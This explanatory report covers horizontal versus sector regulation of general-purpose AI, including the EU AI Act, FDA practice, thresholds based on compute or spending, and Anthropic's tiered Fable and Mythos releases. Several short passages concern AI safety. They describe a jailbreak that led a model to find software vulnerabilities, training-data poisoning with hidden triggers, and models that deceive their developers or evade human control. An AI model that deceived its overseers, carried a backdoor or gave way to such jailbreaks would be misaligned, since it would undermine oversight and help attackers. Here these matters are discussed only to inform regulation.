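# One set of rules or many: horizontal and sector regulation of general-purpose AI

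## What are horizontal and sector rules, and why are general-purpose models hard to place?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. One such model can summarise a patient's medical notes, help a bank assess a loan application and sort intelligence reports for an army. Each of those fields already has its own laws and officials. Governments that want to regulate these models must therefore choose whether to write one set of rules for AI wherever people use it, leave each field to write its own, or combine the two.

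A horizontal rule applies to AI in every field of use. A sector rule applies in only one field, such as medicine or banking, and that field's regulator usually enforces it. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, described a similar choice in February 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act and China was issuing its first rules on algorithms. They found that neither was a pure case, though the EU leaned towards one comprehensive law and China towards separate rules for separate applications. They did not expect either design to work alone. A single law cannot give specific requirements for every application, and a set of unconnected laws would leave firms and regulators with what they called a "compliance mess".

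### Two choices that people often confuse

Lawmakers decide how many fields a rule covers and what triggers the duty. A model-level rule binds the developer of a model, whatever anyone later does with it. A use-level rule applies only when someone puts AI to a particular use, and it may bind the firm that sells the application, the organisation that uses it, or both. Either kind of rule can cover one field or all of them, as these invented examples show.

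| | Model-level rule | Use-level rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Every field** | Anyone who releases a large model must document how they trained and tested it | Anyone who uses AI to decide about a person must tell that person |
| **One field** | A medical regulator must examine a model before medical firms may build on it | A firm that sells diagnostic software must first show that it works |

As Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act contains both kinds of duty in the top row. Real examples for the lower left cell are hard to find. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, came close to providing one in August 2026, when it raised the possibility of holding a file on a general-purpose model. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and firms building on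 the model would still have to prove their own products safe and effective.

The usual vocabulary adds to the confusion. In the Carnegie Endowment analysis, the opposite of "horizontal" is "vertical", which covers both rules for one application and rules for one type of AI. China's regulation of "deep synthesis" (software that generates images, sound or text) is vertical in that sense, but it is not a sector rule, because it could apply to both an advertising agency and a film studio.

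### How developers build and test the two kinds of AI

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators designed most of their current tools for task-specific AI, meaning systems that do one defined job. Developers of a system that reads mammograms, for example, start with that task. They collect images for which they already know the right answer, perhaps from a biopsy, and adjust the system until its predictions match those answers. Engineers call this supervised learning.

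The developers also hold some images back and test the finished system on them. Suppose 60 of 10,000 held-back images show cancer. If the system flags 51 of those 60, its recall (the share of real cases it catches) is 85%, and another laboratory with the same images can check the figure. Wang and colleagues stress the value of such a test to a regulator, because its target is obvious, its inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, and other people can repeat it. An inspector can compare the maker's claim with the result before the product goes on sale.

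Developers of a general-purpose model don't start with a task of that sort. In the first stage, pre-training, they give the model enormous quantities of text and have it predict hidden words. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label anything, which is why engineers call this self-supervised training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. To predict missing words well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which is then useful for many tasks it wasn't trained to do.

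There are two common ways to adapt a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller collection of examples, such as radiology images, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Prompting means that the person who builds or uses the application writes instructions in ordinary language, which leaves the weights unchanged. Either costs far less than training a new model. Task-specific AI usually needs a new model for each new task, whereas a fine-tuner modifies one that already works and, as Wang and colleagues observe, need not know how the original developer built it. The original developer also need not know what the fine-tuner wants the model for, and much of the legal difficulty starts with these gaps in knowledge.

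General-purpose models are also harder to test. Developers score them on benchmarks, which are sets of questions, often multiple choice, meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues consider these scores weakly linked to real work, partly because modest changes in prompting or fine-tuning can make the same model behave differently on what looks like the same job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evaluation gap". No single figure describes a whole model's performance the way the 85% describes the mammogram reader's. A single application of the model is easier to test, since a tester can at least compare a summary with the notes behind it.

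### The chain from developer to user

A firm that builds a task-specific system often works closely with its customer, and both know what the system is for. General-purpose models reach their users through a longer supply chain, in which Teichmann distinguishes four roles. A developer trains the model. A fine-tuner may adapt it to a domain. An integrator builds it into an application and decides the application's purpose, and a deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses the application in its own work. One large company can fill all four roles, but when the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, the roles may be filled by parties who don't know one another.

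The law uses fewer terms. A provider develops a model or a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. The developer and the integrator are therefore both providers, the first of a model and the second of a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between a model and a system with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

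A long chain makes it harder to say who should answer for a harm. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and a model's developer cannot foresee most of its uses. The integrator knows the use but may know little about the model. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for the agency's advisers, warns that a device maker may struggle to learn how a developer trained the underlying model and on what data. If the developer then changes the model, the device may change too, with little say from its maker.

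### Why product law depends on intended purpose

A cook's thermometer and a clinical thermometer may work in the same way, but only the clinical one is a medical device, because its maker sells it for measuring fever. Product regulators use a product's intended purpose to settle most questions about it, including whether their law covers it, how risky it is and what evidence the maker must produce. This lets officials judge a product before it hurts anyone, and a maker who chooses a modest purpose can expect lighter duties.

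In American medical device law, a product's "intended use" is the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA may infer that intent from what they say, how the product is designed, or how they distribute it. The AI Act inherited an equivalent concept, "intended purpose", from European product safety law, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act also defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose, so performance is undefined for a system that has no intended purpose.

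*The European Union AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that product safety regulation suits products with a single purpose, because officials can assess the risks of that purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. The FDA accordingly treats such models as generally not intended for use as medical devices, but a product built on one may well be a device, so medical law applies to individual applications rather than to the model itself.

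Even then, the stated purpose may describe only part of what a product can do. Software that reads mammograms cannot draft a treatment plan, but an application built on a language model often can, unless its builder has found a way to prevent it. Makers also have a reason to state the purpose narrowly. Draft guidelines on the AI Act from 2026 are meant to prevent this. The law firm Freshfields reports that under the guidelines a provider cannot escape the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Gowling WLG, another law firm, reports that a provider of a multi-purpose system must describe its potential uses.

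Regulators still rely on intended use. When the FDA asked for public comment on generative AI devices in August 2026, it proposed new ways of testing them, loosely modeled on how doctors are trained and examined. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) summarizes the FDA's paper and notes that the tests would still be of the finished device, judged by its intended use. She adds that the agency did not explain how makers should set pass marks for a device whose outputs vary.

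### One model, three regulators

Three customers might rent access to the same model, with the same weights, and differ only in the instructions and software they put around it.

The first is a hospital that uses an application to summarise patient notes. If any regulator were involved, it would be the medical device regulator, which in the United States is the FDA. Software that only supports a hospital's administration is generally not a device, but software that analyses a particular patient and offers a diagnosis is. A summariser that seems administrative could count as either, because models sometimes invent content. The FDA gives the example of a tool that is meant to summarise a consultation but might add a diagnosis nobody raised. The model's error rate could then determine whether the hospital has bought an administrative tool or an unapproved diagnostic device.

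The second customer is a bank that uses the model to assess loan applications. Bank supervisors would examine how the bank checks and controls a tool its lending depends on. Officials responsible for consumer protection or discrimination would instead ask whether the bank treats applicants fairly and can explain a rejection to the applicant. In the EU, the AI Act also lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, though National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that in July 2026 lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk uses.

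The third user is an army, which has the model sort intelligence reports by urgency. An error may rank a real warning too low or a false one too high. Usually no outside agency has to approve the software before the army uses it. The defence ministry buys the software, uses it and oversees it through its own testers and lawyers. Legislators and auditors oversee it less closely, and secrecy limits what they see.

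These overseers would have little use for each other's tests. A model that rarely invents diagnoses may still be biased in lending. The case for sector rules rests largely on such differences between uses. But a flaw in the shared model, such as a tendency to drop the word "not" from long documents, could damage all three applications, and an overseer of a single field is poorly placed to notice the pattern. Shared flaws of this kind are the main argument for a horizontal rule.

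### The same choice in patent law

A patent is a government-granted right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for twenty years from the application. In return, the inventor publishes how the invention works. Patent law is largely technology-neutral, meaning that one statute applies the same rule to every technology, including drugs, machine tools and software methods. The industries it covers have little in common. A drug company may spend a decade testing one molecule protected by a handful of patents, while a phone maker sells a device that may involve thousands, many owned by others. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades over whether to keep the single statute or set different rules for different technologies, which is known as tailoring. Legislatures and courts have tried some of both, and the resulting lawsuits have left a record that people can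 count, whereas AI law is too new to have such a record.

Two ideas from that debate are useful for AI. The first is uniformity cost, the loss from applying one rule to cases that would be better served by different rules. Suppose a horizontal law required a person to check every AI summary before anyone acted on it. In the hospital, the check might well be worthwhile. The army would lose most of the speed it bought the tool for, and a bookshop that summarises customer reviews would pay for protection that nobody needs.

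Tailoring reduces that loss, but each new category will lead to boundary disputes, which are disputes over which category, and so which rule, a thing falls under. People could dispute whether the hospital's summariser is administrative software or a medical device. Another dispute concerns fine-tuners, since Teichmann reports that lawyers still cannot say how much someone must change a model before they become the provider of a new one. The boundary of the category "general-purpose" is also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, although it works only on the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt models of this type to tasks such as predicting how proteins interact or designing new peptides. If a law placed heavier duties on general-purpose models, the developer of such a model would have good reason to argue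 that it has only one purpose.

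## Should the law regulate the model or its use?

Few people in this debate want only model-level rules or only use-level rules. They disagree about which kind should do most of the work.

### The case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues favour use-level rules, and their first argument concerns regulators' goals. Systems for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help people make decisions about others. They raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so a legislature can write one set of safeguards for all of them. The uses of a general-purpose model have much less in common. A parent using it to write bedtime stories may worry about unsuitable content, a lawyer about leaked client secrets, and a programmer about security holes in the code. A single rule for the model that covered all three uses would have to leave out the details that make each one risky.

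The uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power its developer used to train it. Officials like these measures because they are easy to define and check. Wang and colleagues consider them poor proxies for harm and describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A computing threshold could catch a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot that took little computing power to train.

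Companies can also get around a technical definition by changing how they make their products. Wang and colleagues cite EU law on genetically modified crops, which covers plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops fell outside the law, although they may pose comparable or greater risks.

Two state bills made a related mistake by pairing a definition of one kind of AI with requirements suited to another. New York's A6453-B defined AI as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which describes task-specific AI, but some of its provisions dealt with the theft of model weights, which is mostly a concern for large generative models. New Mexico's HB 60 had the reverse problem. Its definition included systems that generate content, but it required disclosure of who owned the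 datasets and which "factors in the data" produced an output. The maker of a credit-scoring system could list factors such as income or missed payments, but the developer of a language model has nothing comparable to list. Better definitions might have fixed both bills, so the bills are good evidence that lawmakers should distinguish the two kinds of AI, but weaker evidence against model-level rules in themselves.

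Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators generally focus on applications and their consequences, and use technical proxies sparingly, after weighing the alternatives. They also recommend looking at the whole "risk chain", meaning every step that leads to a harm, including steps that involve no AI.

Rules on use work only if the firm that must comply can learn enough about the model. While the EU was still drafting its AI Act, *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) proposed that a developer that wanted to sell a model for hiring, medicine, education or finance should have to hand over the model itself, with documents about its data and training. The buyer could then test it inside the finished product, and would bear full responsibility for the result. Engler contrasted this with access through an API, where the model stays on the developer's servers. An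 API limits what the buyer can examine, and charges for each use discourage extensive testing. The proposed rule would apply to any pre-trained model in a high-risk field, so lawmakers would not need to define "general-purpose AI".

The proposal assumes that buyers have the staff to use what they receive. A large bank probably does, but a small maker of clinic software may not. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI* records that European civil society groups lobbied against leaving smaller firms with duties "better suited to original developers". A larger gap, which Engler concedes, is that his plan does nothing about what he calls proliferation harms, such as deepfake pornography and harassment, which arise because models are easy to get. The plan might make these harms slightly worse. He doubts that any rule for models could prevent them, and looks instead to measures such as content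 moderation on platforms.

### The case for regulating models

Supporters of model-level rules worry about much larger harms that also come from easy access. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed special rules for "frontier" models, highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. Such a model might help a non-expert make a biological weapon, or it might carry out devastating cyberattacks or evade human control. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies the rules would have bound.

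"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, argues that sector rules are valuable but will probably miss some of the most severe risks. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after a model is released. Users of early language models discovered that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers, which its developers had not foreseen. A regulator therefore cannot know in advance which users to watch. Safeguards also fail, because people keep finding wordings that get around them, which is called jailbreaking. Models can also spread beyond their developer's control. Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights online. The threat of losing a licence can deter a hospital from misusing a model, but not a criminal working from home.

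Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and give officials power to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Developers would test for dangerous abilities before release and let outside experts check the results. In 2023 much of this rested on a forecast, since they did not think any model then in use had abilities this dangerous. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* described that model as capable enough for people to misuse it to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons. Developers have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but this statement is easier to believe because Anthropic gave it as the reason for restrictions that inconvenience paying customers.

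Another argument for model-level rules is that users often cannot find or fix a model's flaws. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that developers may unknowingly train a tendency to deceive into a model, and that its users will rarely be able to detect it. A use-level rule makes little sense if the danger is that the system will defraud its own user. They also describe how an attacker could plant text in the training data that makes a model malfunction when a certain trigger appears. Such a flaw would affect every application built on the model, and only the developer could correct the weights.

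Use-level rules are not always lighter than model-level rules. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision was wide enough to cover an employer who posted a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. They accept that a court might have rejected that reading. A narrower definition would have reduced the burden here too, but a law that covers every important use of AI will always affect far more firms than one that covers a few developers.

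Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort when regulating use is impractical for a given risk, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm. They compare catastrophic misuse of AI with nuclear accidents, which governments try to prevent with detailed rules because compensation afterwards would be inadequate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, also treats rules on frontier AI as a complement to rules on uses. It adds that strict rules in Britain alone might deny people the technology's benefits without much reducing global risk.

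### What should trigger a model-level duty?

If only some models need special rules, the law has to identify them. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with computing power, and cited an estimate that 10<sup>26</sup> operations would pick out models larger than any trained at the time. California's SB 1047 used the same figure and later added a cost threshold of $100 million, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The EU applies a lower computing threshold for its strictest duties. Caputo (2025) explains the appeal of computing thresholds. While developers improved their models mainly through larger pre-training runs, regulators could track the necessary resources and roughly predict the results. The burden of compliance also fell on big companies that could afford it.

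Then improvements began to come from sources other than training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that such a model does better when it has more computing power while answering, which a training threshold does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Training compute is also difficult to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the computing power used to generate training data with other models, and how to treat training runs that fail and restart. If two states chose different rules, one might regulate a model that the other did not.

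A law could instead use test results to decide which models it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers thresholds based on cost, measured abilities and number of users, and suggests ability tests where the aim is to discourage misuse. A high score at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, could bring a model under the rules. This largely answers the complaint about proxies, since officials would measure something close to the ability that worries them. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. Lawmakers could make the tests compulsory, but they would then need another threshold to decide which models must be tested.

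Wang and colleagues have a different objection to testing the model alone. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Wang and colleagues argue that such a test leaves out the users, software and organisations that determine what happens. This is convincing for lending, where bias depends heavily on how the bank sets up its application, but less so for cyberattacks. If a model writes a program that breaks into a common server, a tester can run the program and see that it works without knowing who might later ask for it.

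### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating the company. In their sample wording, the law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or planned to do so in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if internal controls fail. American law therefore often regulates the bank itself, whereas regulators can approve each drug separately because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

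Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach covers dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a valuable training method. A developer might also own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a highly capable agent that lacks sensitive information about pathogens and a weaker model that has it. They counted only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and expected that list to change more slowly than the models.

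Spending is still a proxy, though, so a company that spent $900 million would escape regulation, as would a small team that adapted someone else's model. Anderljung and colleagues report that in March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT from LLaMA. A spending threshold suits dangers that only the richest developers can create, but it will miss those dangers once cheaper methods can create them too.

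In 2026, officials in the US executive branch were considering a version of company-based regulation. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, or that its rules would stifle development. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives a reason not to rely on voluntary promises. It reports that each of the three leading developers had retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years.

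Officials have already acted without a statute. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on criteria it had not specified. Developers whose releases are blocked this way face model-level regulation without a published rule they could follow or challenge. Clear rules might not solve everything, however. A June 2026 paper from the Hoover Institution considers regulating applications broadly feasible, but argues that rules on frontier development are unusually difficult to verify.

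### One model with two sets of safeguards

In its 2026 releases, Anthropic combined control of a model with attention to who was using it, although no statute required this. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released on 9 November are the same underlying model at the same price. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes.

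Much of the difference between Fable and Mythos lies in classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests for danger. When they flag a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model usually answers it. Someone who wants help with a marketing plan gets the full model, but a request to find flaws in a server may go to a weaker one. A security team with access to Mythos can put the same request to the full model. *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Anthropic continues to monitor for misuse after approving users, and keeps their data for 30 days by default to do so.

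The first Fable and Mythos models, released in June, show how hard it was to set the boundary. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and reported that they acted in under 5% of sessions. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the US government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend both models worldwide. The controls lasted 19 days. The uniformity cost was large, because any hospital or bookshop that relied on Fable lost it over a weakness in the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

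Anthropic's new classifier blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The company decided that its biology safeguards had been too strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. These were boundary disputes of a sort, and Anthropic could settle them in weeks by adjusting software. A court would have taken far longer, but it would have heard both sides and given reasons.

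Anthropic's own scores give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. In its comparison tables for cybersecurity and protein design, where the restrictions would probably matter most, it gave figures for Mythos but not for Fable.

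The example weakens the claim that control of a model must be blunt, since a developer can vary one model's behaviour by topic and by user. It also supports Wang and colleagues on an important point, because the same answer can be useful when given to a defender and dangerous when given to a criminal. But it creates a problem for Engler's proposal, because a medical firm that received Fable's weights would have the model behind Mythos without the classifiers Anthropic runs around it.

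Tailoring by user depends on the developer keeping control of the weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without outside classifiers. It also does little about loss of control, since a model that deceives its users could deceive an approved laboratory as well. And someone has to decide who qualifies. R&D World reported in September that access for life scientists was by invitation to selected American organisations, under a programme Anthropic had developed with the US government. By November organisations could apply, but a laboratory that fails to qualify must still compete with others that have the stronger tool.

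### Which harms each kind of rule misses

The table compares typical versions of the three designs, assuming that the model-level rule uses a computing threshold and the company-level rule a spending threshold.

| Harm | Use-level rule | Model-level rule | Company-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's application rejects good borrowers from one group | Covers it, because officials can test the bank's decisions | Mostly misses it, because the bank's set-up matters | Mostly misses it, for the same reason |
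| A criminal uses a leading model to plan a cyberattack | Misses it until after the attack | Covers it, if safeguards hold | Covers it, if safeguards hold |
| A cheap model gives the same criminal similar help | Misses it until after the attack | Misses it | Misses it, if the developer is small |
| A spy steals a developer's training methods | Misses it | Usually misses it, because the methods are not a model | Covers it |
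| A model deceives its developer during training | Misses it | Covers it, if tests can detect deception | Covers it, with the same difficulty |

A criminal who has already downloaded a capable model is largely beyond the reach of all three. Wang and colleagues' idea of a risk chain is most useful here, because someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments can monitor the distribution of biological materials and license researchers who handle dangerous agents, whichever model the person consulted. AI may weaken some of these barriers, for instance by suggesting a weapon that needs only uncontrolled materials, so regulators would have to keep checking which barriers still work. A cyberattack has few physical steps where anyone could intervene, so more of the protection has to come from safeguards on the model and the security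 of the systems under attack.

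## How does the EU combine one AI law with product law?

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI in almost every field outside defence, but also relies on older safety laws for particular products. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an act about AI systems in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

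When a company builds a medical product on a general-purpose model, several sets of rules can therefore apply. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models binds the model's supplier, while medical device law and the Act's rules for AI systems both bind the company. Much of the political argument since 2024 has been about the overlap between the rules for systems and the older product laws.

### What developers of general-purpose models must do

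The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality", the range of tasks it can perform and whether it can be built into other systems, but sets no numerical threshold. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a model probably qualifies if training it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. AlphaFold 3, a borderline case, would fail that test.

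Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to document the model or inform these firms, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

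The systemic-risk category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 1047. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users, which partly answers the complaint that computing thresholds miss small but capable models. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

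The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold. This is less of a problem for those developers, who train the models of this size, than for a company that adapts someone else's model without knowing how much computing power went into it.

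### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

Because the Act states these duties in general terms, the Commission asked independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of systemic-risk models. Those who sign it commit to decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept and to report to regulators on each model. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

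A provider can cite the code as evidence that it complies. But the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that only a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, brings a presumption of conformity. Under this presumption, regulators assume that a firm following the standard has met the law. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

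The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the model chapter. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Office could not impose fines for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and order a provider to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

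In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and expanded the AI Office's powers. The Office is now solely responsible for enforcing the Act on most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It would therefore supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise another firm's recruitment tool built on the same model. The exceptions are mostly for particular sectors. National authorities still supervise systems connected with regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, along with certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. If OpenAI made a medical device, the AI Office would supervise the model inside it but not the device.

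### How an AI system becomes high-risk

The Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. Most systems face no special duties. Some must meet transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are allowed but have the most detailed duties.

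A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services. The Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit. A provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

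The other route to high-risk status is Annex I, a list of EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI that guides a surgical robot would normally qualify. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. It also excluded products from this route if they need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, so a wireless connection alone will not make a product's AI high-risk.

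The core duties are the same on both routes. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, keep records, write instructions, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. The provider carries out this assessment itself for most listed uses, but for regulated products the product law determines who does it. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

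Both routes depend heavily on intended purpose, but the newest prohibition does not. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system for that purpose, or if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards, whatever its stated purpose. The maker of a general-purpose image generator therefore has to consider what people could do with it. Lawmakers could write the rule this way because it covers one well-defined harm. An equivalent rule for everything a language model might do would be much harder to write.

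### When a company that adapts AI becomes a provider

Most duties fall on providers, so a company that adapts someone else's AI needs to know whether it now counts as a provider. A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

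General-purpose systems make that last step easy. Suppose a recruitment agency buys a general chat assistant and instructs it to rank job applicants. The assistant was not high-risk when the agency bought it, but ranking applicants is a purpose on the Annex III list. The agency is now the provider of a high-risk system, even if it wrote only a page of instructions, and must produce the documents and assessment normally required of a software company.

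The agency cannot easily document a system that it did not build. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. This is a weaker version of Engler's proposal that developers hand over the model itself. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will probably do so, since it takes only a sentence in the contract.

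Another clause, which the Omnibus revised, may still help the agency. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine. The clause exempts people who publish free and open-source tools, but not those who publish general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer that posts its weights online could reach a written agreement with firms it has never heard of.

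The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that changes the model itself becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so most companies that fine-tune a model would remain providers of a system only. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, so some of the doubt that Teichmann described remains.

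### The complaint about double regulation

Before the AI Act, medical device law already required the manufacturer of a surgical robot to assess the robot's risks, document its design and, in most cases, pay a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products. The AI Act adds its own requirements for risk management, documentation and quality control, and manufacturers complain that they must prove twice that the same product is safe.

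On paper, the overlap is smaller than this suggests. The manufacturer goes through one conformity assessment under its product law, which also covers the AI requirements, and can add the AI risks to its existing files. The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 justifies the extra requirements as addressing problems specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and weak resistance to attack. But someone still has to work out which requirements the two laws share, and the notified body has to be competent in both.

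The AI Act applies differently to a product depending on which section of Annex I lists the product's law. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act's horizontal requirements apply directly to these products, alongside the product law, and are added to the sector's own procedure. Section B includes the laws on cars, trains and aircraft. Almost none of the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in those products. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed sector rules under the transport laws.

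DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, asked lawmakers to move every sector with existing product safety rules from Section A to Section B, so that the authorities each industry already knew could deal with AI. It based much of its case on cost, citing Commission analysis that a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 in each later year. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, described a small legal technology firm that faced about a thousand pages of relevant rules, more than it could study systematically. Both groups are interested parties, though the difficulty for a small firm is easy to believe.

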